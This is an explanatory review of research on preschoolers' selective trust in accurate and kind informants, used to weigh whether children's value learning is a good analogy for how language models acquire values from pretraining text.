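# Children's selective trust in reliable and kind informants, compared with how language models learn from text

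## Selective trust and the comparison with AI training

Selective trust is the readiness to accept information from some people more than from others. Psychologists have studied it for about twenty years, mostly in children aged two to six, who depend on other people for much of what they know and can check little of it themselves. The research is also relevant to AI safety. Language models learn from human writing, somewhat as children learn from human talk, and people in the field disagree about whether the way children acquire their values helps predict the values a model will end up with.

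### One child and two informants

A four-year-old at a child-care centre in Buffalo, New York, watches a film of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt. A man puts a brush between them and asks each woman to name it. The woman in pink calls it a brush, and the woman in yellow calls it a plate. The experimenter stops the film, repeats both answers and asks the child what she thinks. They repeat this with a spoon, a bottle and a doll, and the woman in yellow is wrong every time, calling the spoon a duck and the doll a cup. Then the man brings out a grey rubber squeegee. The woman in pink calls it a toma, the woman in yellow calls it a gobi, and the child has to pick a name.

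Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, ran this procedure with 41 three- and four-year-olds. The two women are informants, people the child can learn from, and what they tell her is testimony, as opposed to what she finds out for herself. In this two-informant method, two informants who differ in one known respect make conflicting claims about something new, and the child chooses between them. Here they differ in past accuracy. Other experimenters have varied age, accent, kindness or confidence and kept the rest of the procedure much the same.

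Researchers put up to three questions to the child, and Pasquini and colleagues used them all.

- **The ask question** comes before the women have named the new object. The child sees a photograph of it and says which of the two she would like to ask.
- **The endorse question** comes after both have spoken. The child says whether she thinks the thing is a toma or a gobi.
- **The explicit judgment question** is about the women themselves. In the first version the experimenter said that one of them was not very good at answering, and asked which. Some children, mostly three-year-olds, balked at this in a film where both women had made mistakes, since neither seemed very good to them. In a second experiment the researchers therefore asked about each woman separately and then asked who was better.

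The task developed in stages. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) had children identify the unreliable speaker and then learn new names from the pair. Koenig and Harris (2005) added the ask question in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*. Pasquini and colleagues then made the task easier to follow by using four familiar objects instead of three and keeping the women in the same seats. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) also lists the experimenter's repetition of both answers among the changes.

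The three questions may not measure the same thing. Many researchers pool the ask and endorse answers, but Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, an analysis of 63 papers covering 6,525 children, argue for keeping them separate. A child can endorse "toma" with only a view about the object's name, but to choose whom to ask, she needs a view about what each woman knows. It is less clear what the explicit judgment question measures. Some researchers use it as a memory check and drop the children who fail it, but a child who calls someone a bad namer may be attributing a lasting trait to her, not just remembering four mistakes. Answering one question can also affect the answer to another. A child who has just said aloud that the woman in pink is better may pick "toma" to avoid contradicting herself.

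A child who has noticed nothing about the informants can still say "toma" by guessing. With two options, guessing gives the accurate informant's answer half the time, so a score of 50%, which researchers call chance, shows no preference. One child's answers are weak evidence, because over four endorse questions a pure guesser gets all four right one time in sixteen, and three or more right five times in sixteen. Researchers therefore average over a group and test whether the average differs reliably from 50%. In the film with the brush, four-year-olds endorsed the accurate woman's word 88% of the time (95% confidence interval 80% to 96%), which guessing would be very unlikely to produce. A child who simply likes yellow would score 0% or 100% depending on which woman wore the yellow shirt. To make such preferences cancel out across the group, the woman in yellow was the accurate one for half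 the children.

The method forces children to choose between informants, so it measures only which one they prefer. A child who strongly prefers one woman might still believe the other if she were the only person in the room. Sobel and Finiasz consider studies with a single informant closer to ordinary life, because people outside the laboratory rarely give conflicting names for the same object in quick succession.

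### Why a learner would judge the source

A child can't work out what a squeegee is called by examining it, because the link between a word and a thing is a convention that she can only learn from someone who already knows it. If one person calls the object a "toma" and another calls it a "gobi", she can't test either name against the object, and nothing else she knows makes one more plausible, so she can only do better than guess by going by who is speaking.

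Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) present the general theory of this predicament in *Epistemic Vigilance*. They acknowledge that other people are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't, so even blind reliance on others might be worthwhile if honest error were the only danger. The bigger problem is that speakers and listeners want different things. Listeners gain by learning something true and relevant, while speakers gain by producing some effect in the listener, which a falsehood sometimes does better. If listeners had no defence, they could lose more by listening than they gained. Yet people communicate all the time, which suggests that they adjust their trust well enough for listening to be beneficial on average. Sperber and colleagues call the mental mechanisms that make these adjustments epistemic vigilance.

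On their account, a reliable informant is both competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this audience. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. For example, a dealer may be an excellent guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Calibrating trust that finely takes effort, so people also rely on rough general impressions of who is trustworthy. The film with the brush concerns only competence, because nothing in it suggests that the woman in yellow means harm.

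People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd. We don't expect strangers to barge into us, but we loosely watch where they are going, usually without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. They also separate understanding a claim from accepting it, a distinction that matters for language models. To work out what a speaker means, a listener has to take the claim provisionally as something she might believe, but she may not go on to believe it.

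An older view is that children have no such defences. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that God had planted two matching dispositions in human nature, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. He called the second the principle of credulity and wrote that it "is unlimited in children, until they meet with instances of deceit and falsehood" (quoted in Diller, 2010, *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*). Reid argued that if children's trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with them, and the wisest adults would be the most trusting. Because trust is instead strongest in childhood and experience restrains it, he concluded that it must be there from the start. He also thought children needed it, since a child who believed nothing without proof could never be taught. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, also thought that children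 become able to doubt what others tell them only relatively late. More recently, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that children have so much to absorb that it is "no wonder that child brains are gullible" (quoted in Jarrett, 2005, *You would say that*).

The evidence counts against Piaget's version. Sperber and colleagues cite work in which 16-month-old infants notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they believe to be false. Reid's version is harder to refute than people sometimes suppose, because he said that trust is unlimited only until children meet with falsehood. A child who has just heard a woman call a brush a plate has met with falsehood, so his theory predicts the selective choice of "toma". It is still disputed whether a listener believes by default and checks what she hears only when something prompts her, or checks all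 along.

Evidence from adults once seemed to favour belief by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meanings of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, as if people believe a statement first and correct it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues answer that those statements didn't matter to the participants, who therefore had no reason to spend effort doubting them, and that the effect disappeared in a later experiment where the falsehoods did matter, such as whether a certain man was a good father. They also ask how a listener could recognise when scrutiny is needed if she weren't already paying some attention.

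### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a vast body of text, including books, web pages, forum arguments and computer code. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers after its predictions to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of document in the manner of almost any kind of author. In post-training, developers turn this general predictor into an assistant. They typically train it on examples of good replies, then have it produce many replies, score them, and adjust it towards the ones that score well. Anthropic's *The persona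 selection model* (2026) describes the result as a character, "the Assistant", that the model simulates in its half of a dialogue, and treats that character's traits as a key factor in determining how the system behaves.

Suppose the pretraining text included a transcript of the film from Buffalo. Pretraining would adjust the model to predict "toma" when the woman in pink speaks and "gobi" when the woman in yellow does. It would apply the same rule to both, and neither adjustment would be a judgment about what a squeegee is called. Both sides of the argument below can cite this example as support.

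### The argument

Some researchers think that human development is a good place to look for clues about AI. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope set out on the podcast AXRP (2023), approaches AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend) through what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The hopeful inference is that if ordinary exposure to other people gives most children tolerably decent and stable values, exposure to human text may do something similar for a model. Research on selective trust suggests an objection to that inference:

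1. Children pick up much of their morality by watching and listening to other people.
2. Pretraining resembles this, since it also forms a learner by exposing it to what people say and do.
3. So the stable values of most human adults look like evidence that models trained on human text will acquire similar values.
4. But children learn more readily from informants who have been accurate, competent or kind, and this selectivity helps to explain how their values turn out.
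5. Pretraining applies the same rule to every author in the text, good or bad.
6. Nothing else in the making of a model fully makes up for that difference.
7. So the stable values of human adults are weaker evidence about the values of AI systems than they first appear.

The conclusion only weakens an analogy, and does not by itself give a reason to expect bad values in a model. The first premise has a long history. Reid thought that most people's opinions, virtues and vices come from habit, imitation and instruction, with reason playing little part. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and the film with the brush is not enough to support it, because learning the word for a squeegee is very different from learning that cruelty is wrong.

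An example in an online exchange, *nature less than nurture for ais*, lends some intuitive support to the case for a gap between child and model. In it, an AI is raised by next-token training on what its loving mother says. When she begins "How are", the AI finishes her sentence, including the endearment, whereas a child would answer her. The AI takes on the other person's part in the conversation, whoever that person is, without ever deciding whether to. One participant replied that developers could avoid this by marking which text the model observes and which it produces.

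There are other reasons to doubt the analogy, which should be kept separate from selective trust. If Anyone Builds It's *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that human empathy relies on a shortcut, because people can use their own brains to model others with similar brains, whereas an AI has to learn from scratch about beings unlike itself. If that is right, the analogy is weak even if selective trust contributes nothing to human values.

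On the opposing view, pretraining has no filter but doesn't need one, because predicting what an author will write doesn't require believing it. A detective can predict a swindler's next move without becoming a swindler, and one who had only met honest people would be worse at the job. In the terms of Sperber and colleagues, pretraining would supply understanding of both honest and dishonest authors, and something like acceptance would come later, when post-training settles which character the model plays. A defender of the original argument can answer that people can understand without accepting because they have mechanisms for it, and that we need evidence that training produces anything comparable in a model.

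The transcript of the film gives the opposing view some further support. To predict "gobi" only when the woman in yellow speaks, a model must track who says what. Over a large corpus, it might predict better by also tracking who tends to be right, so it could learn to discount unreliable sources without being explicitly trained to do so. Researchers have begun to use the literature on human trust to test models directly. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) draws on the experiments with preschoolers to study how language models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony. *Under the Influence* (2026) bases its notion of vigilance partly on the same literature and applies it to models carrying out tasks.

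Finally, the opposing view can question how much children's own selectivity achieves. The preferences found with the two-informant method don't all track an informant's merit. Sobel and Finiasz note findings that children are swayed by an attractive face, which is no evidence of what a person knows. Parents also decide much of whom a small child hears before the child chooses anyone, just as developers decide which text goes into training. If human values are stable mainly because adults choose whom children hear, then children's own selectivity explains less than the fourth premise requires, and the closest counterpart in AI is the selection of training data.

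## How children keep track of who has been accurate

How much children's selectivity can explain depends first on how well they choose whom to trust. Past accuracy is the natural place to start because an experimenter can set it exactly by deciding how many familiar objects each informant gets wrong.

### Three-year-olds and four-year-olds

In *Trust in Testimony*, the three- and four-year-olds who could identify the reliable or the unreliable speaker across two tasks then preferred the reliable speaker's names for new objects. So preschoolers can use accuracy when they keep track of which speaker was reliable, but we can't tell from this finding how many of them do.

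Koenig and Harris ran three experiments with 119 children and found a difference between three- and four-year-olds. In the first, children heard an accurate speaker and an inaccurate one. Four-year-olds predicted which speaker would be right in future, chose to ask her and endorsed what she said, but three-year-olds did none of these things reliably. In the second, the poor informant said she didn't know the objects' names, and both age groups preferred the knowledgeable speaker. In the third, children extended their preference from the names of objects to what the objects were for, which suggests that they had learned something about the speaker and not just about her vocabulary.

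To explain why three-year-olds cope with ignorance but not with error, Koenig and Harris suggested that children this young don't yet understand that a person can sincerely hold a false belief. They can make sense of a woman who says she doesn't know what a brush is called, but may be baffled by one who calls it a plate.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this idea by showing children a crayon box with birthday candles inside. A child who understands false belief will say that a friend who hasn't looked in the box would expect crayons. Eighteen children got every question of this kind wrong, yet they averaged 19.7 out of 30 across all the questions about the informants, where guessing would give 15. They evidently didn't need to understand false belief to prefer the more accurate woman. But even four-year-olds scored no better than chance on the candle task, so it could easily have missed a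 weaker connection between the two.

Losing track of which woman was which better explains the three-year-olds' results. In the easier version of the task that Pasquini and colleagues used, where the experimenter also referred to the women by shirt colour, three-year-olds endorsed the accurate woman's words 67% of the time. This was less often than four-year-olds did, but more often than chance.

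### Avoiding any error or comparing rates

Most people are right about some things and wrong about others, so a child needs some way to decide whom to trust. She might trust anyone who has been right at least once, or only people she has never seen make a mistake. She might also compare how often each person has been wrong, which is more demanding.

Pasquini and colleagues separated these possibilities by varying how many of the four familiar objects each woman named correctly. If one woman gets three right and the other gets none, a child who trusts only people who make no mistakes has no reason to prefer either, since both have made some. If one gets all four right and the other gets one, a child who is satisfied by a single correct answer has no reason to choose between them. A child who compares error rates should prefer the more accurate woman in both cases.

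Each child in Buffalo saw films of both kinds and the film with the brush, in which the score was four to none. The researchers then ran a second experiment with 57 children in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts. They dropped five of these children for agreeing with a wrong name when the right one was also offered. The table shows the percentage of trials on which children endorsed the name that the more accurate woman gave a new object.

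| Familiar objects each woman named correctly | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 67% | 88% |
| First experiment: 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 50% (chance) | 80% |
| First experiment: 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 | 68% | 80% |
| Second experiment: 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 55% (not reliably above chance) | 69% |
| Second experiment: 3 of 4 against 1 of 4 | 51% (chance) | 62% |

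Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman only when she had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues infer that children this age trust both women at first and stop trusting anyone who makes an error. That would explain why some of them were unwilling to say which of two women was not very good when both had made mistakes.

Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in all three films of the first experiment, but they could have done so without comparing how often each woman was right. Two crude rules would have been enough, to trust anyone who is always right and to distrust anyone who is always wrong, since at least one of them applied in every film. The researchers therefore added a film in which one woman gets three objects right and the other gets one, so that neither rule applies. Four-year-olds still endorsed the more accurate woman's words more often than chance, so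 they can't have relied on those two rules alone.

When Pasquini and colleagues pooled all three kinds of question in the first experiment, three-year-olds' accuracy differed reliably between the films. They chose correctly 69% and 73% of the time when one woman was always right, and 54% of the time when neither was. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the fact that they beat chance in some films and not in others, since a small sample could produce that pattern by luck.

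Unexpectedly, three-year-olds who saw the film in which one woman was right three times and the other once correctly said which woman was better more often than chance (68%), although both had made errors. Pasquini and colleagues say they can't explain this. Perhaps three-year-olds notice differences in error rate before they act on them, but a single result is weak evidence for that idea.

The main evidence that four-year-olds compare rates is the 62% in the last row. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 72%, and the same children scored 53% on the question of whom to ask, which is no better than guessing. This film is the closest to ordinary life, where hardly anyone is always right or always wrong. So by age four, children seem able to compare two imperfect informants, but not very well.

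It is also unclear what children count. Pasquini and colleagues suggest a simple model in which each informant starts at zero and loses a point for every error. An informant with one error would then score −1 and an informant with three would score −3, and children might find it hard to act on a gap of only two points. But the results fit equally well if children track the proportion of claims that were wrong.

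Tracking the proportion of correct answers and counting errors can lead a child to different judgments when one informant talks more than another. Suppose Ann names four objects and gets them all right, Beth names eight and gets four right, and Carol names four and gets none right. A child who goes by proportions should rank Ann above Beth and Beth above Carol. If she counts only errors, she should see no difference between Beth and Carol, who have made four each. Pasquini and colleagues proposed this test for later work. The result matters because a child who counted only errors would trust her parents least, having heard them talk the most.

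Preschoolers can remember for at least a week which informant was accurate. In *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure to accuracy information*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested three- and four-year-olds right after the informants had named familiar objects, then again a day and a week later. The preference for the accurate informant weakened slightly over the week but persisted in both age groups. This also makes it less likely that the children had taken the wrong names for a game.

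### When accuracy competes with age and familiarity

The women in these films were strangers of about the same age, and a child could judge them only by their answers. Outside the laboratory, a child usually knows something about a person before that person makes a claim the child can check.

Jaswal and Neely (2006), in *Adults Don't Always Know Best*, gave preschoolers two informants, an adult and a child. As Sobel and Finiasz describe the study, preschoolers who knew nothing else about the pair relied on the adult for the names of new objects. When the adult had misnamed familiar objects and the child had named them correctly, they relied on the child instead. Preferring adults is a sensible starting point because adults generally know more words, but it would serve a child badly on some subjects, such as Sobel and Finiasz's example of the names of Pokémon characters.

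Children's preference for familiar people was harder to change, at least among the youngest. Corriveau and Harris filmed two preschool teachers from different sites in Buffalo and showed the film to children at both. Each teacher was familiar to one group and a stranger to the other, so any general preference for one woman's face or manner would cancel out. In the first of two experiments, 20 three-year-olds and 21 four-year-olds watched the teachers give conflicting names and uses for new objects. Both age groups preferred to ask their own teacher and to endorse what she said. The teachers also rated how close they were to each child and how much conflict they had with that child, but neither rating predicted the children's choices.

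Next, one of the teachers named four familiar objects correctly and the other got all four wrong. For half the children, their own teacher made the errors, such as calling a spoon a duck. All 41 children still named the four objects correctly themselves. When learning new words, three-year-olds continued to prefer their own teacher, almost regardless of whether she had been right. Four-year-olds trusted her more than before if she had been right, and showed no preference between the two teachers if she had been wrong. A second experiment added five-year-olds, bringing the total to 61 children. Of the three age groups, the five-year-olds lost the most trust in their own teacher when she made the errors.

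Three-year-olds stopped trusting a stranger after one mistake but kept trusting their own teacher after four in a row. They may have failed to take the teacher's errors into account, but their trust could also be quite reasonable. A teacher has correctly named hundreds of things in front of the child, and four errors barely change that record. By that standard, the five-year-olds overreacted. The results fit both explanations, because a child would keep trusting the teacher whether she ignored the errors or weighed them against a long history.

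Either way, the finding limits how far children's sensitivity to accuracy can support the argument about values. Young children learn most from familiar adults, who have both advantages from the start. If three-year-olds barely revise their trust in these adults after a run of obvious errors, their sensitivity to accuracy will protect them mainly from the errors of strangers.

### The results taken together

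Two groups of researchers have pooled this literature, and they disagree about how much improves with age.

Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, combined 51 studies containing 88 experiments with children aged three to six. All the studies used two informants. The researchers ran three meta-analyses, which statistically average results across studies. The first covers informants who differ in knowledge, including past accuracy, the second covers social characteristics, and the third covers cases where knowledge and social characteristics conflict. In the first, children favoured the knowledgeable informant, with a pooled effect that Tong and colleagues class as medium to large. Four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to endorse what the knowledgeable informant said.

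Sobel and Finiasz looked only at word learning, but they also included children under three and studies with a single informant. The 63 papers they analysed contain 105 studies, which they divided into 666 results, each for one age group answering one type of question in one condition. For each result they calculated the proportion of appropriate answers, usually those that favoured the more competent informant, and looked for what made it higher or lower.

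Sobel and Finiasz found that older children did not endorse the better informant's word more often than younger children did. Age explained less than half a percent of the variation in endorsement, which is indistinguishable from zero. It explained about 8% of the variation in whom children chose to ask, and about 3% in their explicit judgments of who was good at naming. Sobel and Finiasz conclude that even very young children can use a good informant's words selectively, and that a more reflective understanding of who knows what develops with age. They add that children who choose to ask the inaccurate informant may not be making a mistake, since they might want to hear more from someone who strangely calls a spoon a duck.

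This seems to conflict with Tong and colleagues' finding that four-year-olds endorse more selectively than three-year-olds. The mix of methods may explain much of the disagreement. When Sobel and Finiasz looked only at tests where two informants gave conflicting names, children under four performed close to chance and older children were clearly above it. When a single informant supplied the name, every age group was above chance. Researchers who test toddlers often use one informant, so the youngest children in the analysis tended to get the easier test. Averaging over both kinds of test could easily hide an improvement with age on the harder one. If so, the lack of change in endorsement with age is weaker evidence for an early ability than it seems.

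In the analysis's 228 results where informants differed only in accuracy or expertise, children endorsed the more competent one 67% of the time. That average includes toddlers and some subtle contrasts between informants, but it is well below the 88% that four-year-olds reached in the film with the brush. An average of 67% could arise if a third of the children always chose the more competent informant and the rest guessed, or if every child slightly favoured that informant.

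For the argument about values, this means that a source's accuracy has a modest effect on what children accept, and they still often accept what a less accurate source tells them. The effect could add up over thousands of conversations, but these experiments didn't measure that.

Some of the 67% may come from the procedure. Children endorsed the better informant more often when the experimenter had first asked them whom they would like to ask, and this effect grew with age, perhaps because they wanted to avoid contradicting themselves. Sobel and Finiasz recommend that researchers stop asking the same child both questions. The explicit judgment question did not affect the other answers. Answers also did not depend on whether the informants were photographs, videos, puppets or live actors, although few studies used live actors to measure anything but endorsement.

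Any analysis of published papers will exaggerate an effect if researchers tend not to publish studies that fail to find it. Small studies are the easiest to abandon, so one sign of this bias would be unusually high scores in the published studies with small samples. Sobel and Finiasz found no relation between sample size and performance, which is some evidence against this bias.

A bigger worry is that the studies draw on a narrow range of children. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a systematic review, covers 45 studies from 2008 to 2018, 27 of them from laboratories in the United States. Among the 33 papers that reported ethnicity and social class, 88% had mostly white samples and 76% had mostly middle-class ones. Only three of the 45 compared children across countries. The main effect has appeared often enough that it is unlikely to be a fluke, but it has been shown mainly in children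 from one part of the world.

### Whether toddlers do it too

If selective trust helps to shape children's values, the age at which it begins matters, because children learn a great deal from other people by the age of three. The evidence on whether they trust selectively before then is contested.

Most researchers who study toddlers, typically 18 to 24 months old, have introduced each child to only one informant. Some children meet a speaker who names familiar objects correctly, and others meet one who names them incorrectly. The speaker then teaches the child a new word, and the researchers test whether the child learned it. Several teams have found that toddlers learn the word in both cases but do somewhat better with the accurate speaker, which looks like an early form of selective trust.

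Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, point out that a toddler may instead be confused or unsettled by an adult who seriously calls a dog an apple, and so may do worse at everything that follows. Two earlier studies of 18-month-olds support this reading. Infants who had met an inaccurate speaker were worse at finding an object she had just named, but they were also worse at finding a ball. Distrust of the speaker's new words wouldn't explain the trouble with the ball, because the infants already knew that word.

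The two-informant method avoids this problem because every child meets both the bizarre speaker and the normal one. Confusion might lower a child's overall performance, but it gives her no reason to favor the accurate speaker.

Schmid and colleagues therefore adapted the method for 24-month-olds. On a screen, one woman named familiar things correctly and another named them wrongly. Both then used the same new word, "toma", but for different plush toys. A man's voice asked where the toma was, while an eye-tracker recorded which toy the child looked at. Looking is easier for two-year-olds than answering, so it might reveal a preference that they can't yet express. Afterwards, the children chose between the real toys.

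In a second version of the test, the voice asked for a "blicket", a word neither woman had used. If a child believes the accurate woman, the child already has a name for that woman's toy and should take "blicket" to mean the other toy.

Five-year-olds behaved as selective trust predicts. When the voice asked for the toma, they looked more at the accurate woman's toy, and 26 of 36 picked it by hand. When asked for the blicket, 25 of 36 picked the other toy. They did so even though they hadn't watched the accurate woman any longer than the inaccurate one.

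The two-year-olds showed no sign of it. After hearing "toma", they did not look more at either toy. When they chose by hand, 12 of 32 took the accurate woman's toy, 17 took the inaccurate woman's, and three chose both or neither. The researchers then doubled the number of times each woman said the word and tested 36 new children. Eye-tracking again showed no preference. Of the 35 children who also chose by hand, 20 took the accurate woman's toy and 14 the other, a split well within what chance would produce.

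Schmid and colleagues ran a third study to check whether the films were just too hard for two-year-olds to learn from. In this one, the women used different words for their toys, so nothing they said conflicted. This time the two-year-olds looked at the right toy when they heard its name, and did so equally for both women, even though one of them had just misnamed every object.

That rules out the simplest explanation for the earlier failures, but others remain possible. Children in the third study never had to hold two competing claims in mind and choose between them, so the earlier failures could reflect difficulty with that task rather than the lack of any sense of who is reliable. The samples were also small, and children of this age sometimes learn less from a screen than from a person in the room. The results are therefore evidence against a strong preference at 24 months, but a weak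 one is still possible.

The best counterevidence comes from Luchkina, Sobel and Morgan (2018), who introduced 18-month-olds to an accurate and an inaccurate speaker, then had only one of them teach a new word. Schmid and colleagues report that the infants learned the word only from the accurate speaker. Because all the infants had met the inaccurate speaker, general confusion is a less convincing explanation here.

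But preschoolers in similar studies accepted new words from both speakers when nobody contradicted them. Schmid and colleagues note that the difference between the age groups may come from the measure, because the infants' score depended on where they looked and the preschoolers' on which object they chose. The results therefore don't necessarily show that 18-month-olds are harder to mislead than four-year-olds.

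Two other teams gave toddlers conflicting claims about where someone had hidden an object. Three-year-olds sided with the more reliable speaker and two-year-olds didn't, which agrees with the results for "toma". But an error about a hiding place is weaker evidence of incompetence than an error about what a dog is called, so a two-year-old who ignores it isn't necessarily naive.

Schmid and colleagues speculate that children change strategy as they grow. Infants and toddlers would trust by default, which carries little risk as long as the people around them are well-meaning and know more than they do. Preschoolers, who meet more people and have more specialised things to learn, would start to keep track of individuals. On this account, the quality of a child's early learning depends on which adults happen to be around her, and she starts judging their accuracy only later.

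## What children infer about an informant

A four-year-old who hears a woman call a brush a plate tends to reject the same woman's name for a squeegee. Psychologists disagree about why the error leads the child to do this. The answer matters to the argument about values because nearly all the evidence for selectivity so far concerns words. A child who concludes only that the woman is bad at naming things has no reason to doubt what she says about how to treat other people, but a child who concludes that the woman is a liar has good reason to.

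### Four accounts

The simplest account explains selective trust through attention, without any judgment about the speaker. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) summarises this view, which comes from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. When a speaker names a familiar object correctly, her word matches what the child sees, whereas a wrong name clashes with what the child expected. The child comes to pay more attention to the speaker whose words match, and so picks up more of what that speaker says later. If Heyes is right, children should attend more to the accurate speaker, and the children who do so most should be the most selective. A speaker's errors should also matter only if they come before she teaches the new word, because a shift in attention can't affect a lesson that is already over.

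Alternatively, the child may form a general impression of each woman as good or bad, which psychologists call a halo effect. If so, the child should prefer the accurate woman for everything, including lifting heavy boxes. Any other good quality, such as strength, should also make an informant more believable.

A child might instead infer a specific trait, such as being good with words, and rely on the informant only where that trait helps. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy argue in *The Development of Selective Trust* that preschoolers can do this, though they don't always. This account predicts narrower preferences than a halo effect does. It also predicts that a child who lacks the concept of a trait can't use that trait to choose between informants.

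*Knowledge matters* (Sobel and Kushnir, 2013) gives the broadest account, arguing that children judge testimony by rational inference from what they already know about the physical and social world. An error's effect on a child's trust should then depend on how the child explains it. Someone who misnames a brush may still be the best person to ask what is in a box, if she has looked inside. Trait reasoning fits within this account as one kind of knowledge that a child can draw on, so the two differ mainly in scope.

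### Does the child just stop listening?

The experiment with the two "tomas" counts against the attention account, because the five-year-olds watched both women about equally. Schmid and colleagues also found that children who had watched the accurate woman relatively more during the lesson were no more likely to choose her toy, whether the researchers measured choice by the children's gaze or by their hand movements.

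A child can look at a speaker without listening, and a sample of 36 children may be too small to detect a weak association. But the eye-tracking data were evidently meaningful, because where the five-year-olds looked when they heard the question predicted which toy they then chose by hand.

Schütte and colleagues ran a neater test by putting the lesson before the errors. An experimenter told 42 five-year-olds that she built toys and needed a part called a "Mido", but didn't know which of two objects it was. On a screen, two women each said there was only one Mido, but they pointed to different objects. The experimenter then left the child alone to watch the same women name a baby, an apple, a ball and a bicycle. One got everything wrong, calling the baby a car and the apple a house. When the experimenter came back and asked which object was the Mido, 29 of the 42 children chose the one the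 accurate woman had pointed to. When the objects were printed on paper and neither woman was in sight, 31 chose that object.

When the children first heard the word, they had no reason to attend to one woman more than the other, so they must have gone back to the claim later and judged it by what they had learned since. Their looking times fit this reading. While the women named familiar objects, the children who went on to choose the accurate woman's object watched each woman for an average of 28 seconds.

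Schütte and colleagues also asked the children to explain their choice. Of the 17 who mentioned how well the women named things, 16 had chosen the accurate woman's object, compared with 13 of the other 25. Some of this difference would appear even if children made up their reasons afterwards, because a child who had sided with the inaccurate woman could hardly give her reliability as the reason. With that caveat, the children who reasoned about reliability seem to have produced the whole effect.

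Forty of the 42 children could say which woman was better at naming things, but far fewer chose her object. So a child can know who is more reliable and still not act on that knowledge.

### Remembering a claim without accepting it

Children can remember what a poor informant said without accepting it, so they aren't simply tuning the informant out. In Sabbagh and Shafman's (2009) *How children block learning from ignorant speakers*, as Schmid and colleagues describe the experiment, a speaker told four- and five-year-olds that she didn't know what a word meant and then guessed which object it named. Afterwards the children could report what she had called the object, but they didn't give her word when asked for the object's name.

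The two questions test different kinds of memory. "She called this a toma" records an event, and a child can remember it without deciding whether the speaker was right. "This is a toma" is a belief about the object, which the child will use when she talks to other people. The children in Sabbagh and Shafman's study, who had barely started school, remembered what the speaker called the object but didn't form the belief that this was its name. Sperber and colleagues draw the same distinction between understanding a claim and accepting it.

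Children can easily remember a claim without accepting it when the speaker says, as she makes it, that she is only guessing. This is harder when they have to work out from past errors that a confident speaker is unreliable. The Mido experiment helps with the harder case because Schütte and colleagues only kept children who could say which object each woman had called the Mido. These children remembered both claims and most accepted one, although neither woman had expressed any doubt.

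Mangardich and Sabbagh (2018), in *Children remember words from ignorant speakers but do not attach meaning*, tested whether children learn an ignorant speaker's words in the ordinary way and are just reluctant to repeat them. They taught new words to 48 children with an average age of six and a half, some from a knowledgeable speaker and some from an ignorant one, and measured the brain's electrical activity. The ignorant speaker's words were familiar to the children but had no meaning for them. This suggests that children discount what an ignorant speaker says while they are learning, and not only when they answer.

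These findings matter for the comparison with language models because pretraining trains a model to predict what a speaker will say. A child who has stored only "she called this a toma" could make that prediction, but the child also decides not to use the word herself. A test of memory alone would miss this selectivity. It is less clear how long children keep remembering a claim separate from accepting it. Schmid and colleagues say only that children can recall the ignorant speaker's claim right after the lesson, and a child who later remembered the word but forgot who said it might come to accept it.

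### A general impression or a specific trait

Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011), in *The good, the strong, and the accurate*, tested the halo effect against rival explanations with 60 children aged three to five at a science museum. Half of the children watched one puppet name familiar things correctly while another got them wrong. The other half watched one puppet lift boxes and baskets that another couldn't lift. All the children then had to say which puppet had named a new object correctly. They also had to say which had lifted a wooden block in a film that showed only the lifter's arms.

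Children drew narrow conclusions from a puppet's accuracy. Of those who had compared the puppets' naming, 73% accepted the accurate puppet's new word, but only 37% thought that she had lifted the block, a rate not reliably different from guessing. They expected her to be better at naming other objects, but not at throwing basketballs, sharing cookies or even knowing what animals eat. They called her smarter, but not stronger or nicer.

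Strength had a much broader effect. Children who had seen the puppets lift things expected the strong one to do better at all five activities and rated her smarter and nicer. Of these children, 68% also accepted the name she gave the new object, though with so few children this could be due to chance.

*Children's selective trust decisions* (Hermes, Behne and colleagues, 2018) also reports a halo effect from accuracy. Seventy-five four- and five-year-olds watched two pairs of puppets. In one pair, a puppet gave an expert's name for a familiar thing, such as "ski jacket" for a jacket, while her partner called it a pullover. In the other, one puppet lifted heavy things like a sack of potatoes, while her partner failed to lift a cup. The children preferred the better puppet of each pair both for naming unknown objects and for tasks that required strength. They chose her more often when her skill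 was relevant to the task, but still well above chance when it was not.

Hermes and colleagues suspect that the earlier comparison was uneven, because Fusaro's weak puppet said she would lift each object and then didn't, which made her wrong as well as weak. That would help explain why strength had the bigger effect, but not why accuracy had so little effect beyond naming. The accurate puppet in the later experiment may have been more impressive, since she knew more than the child did.

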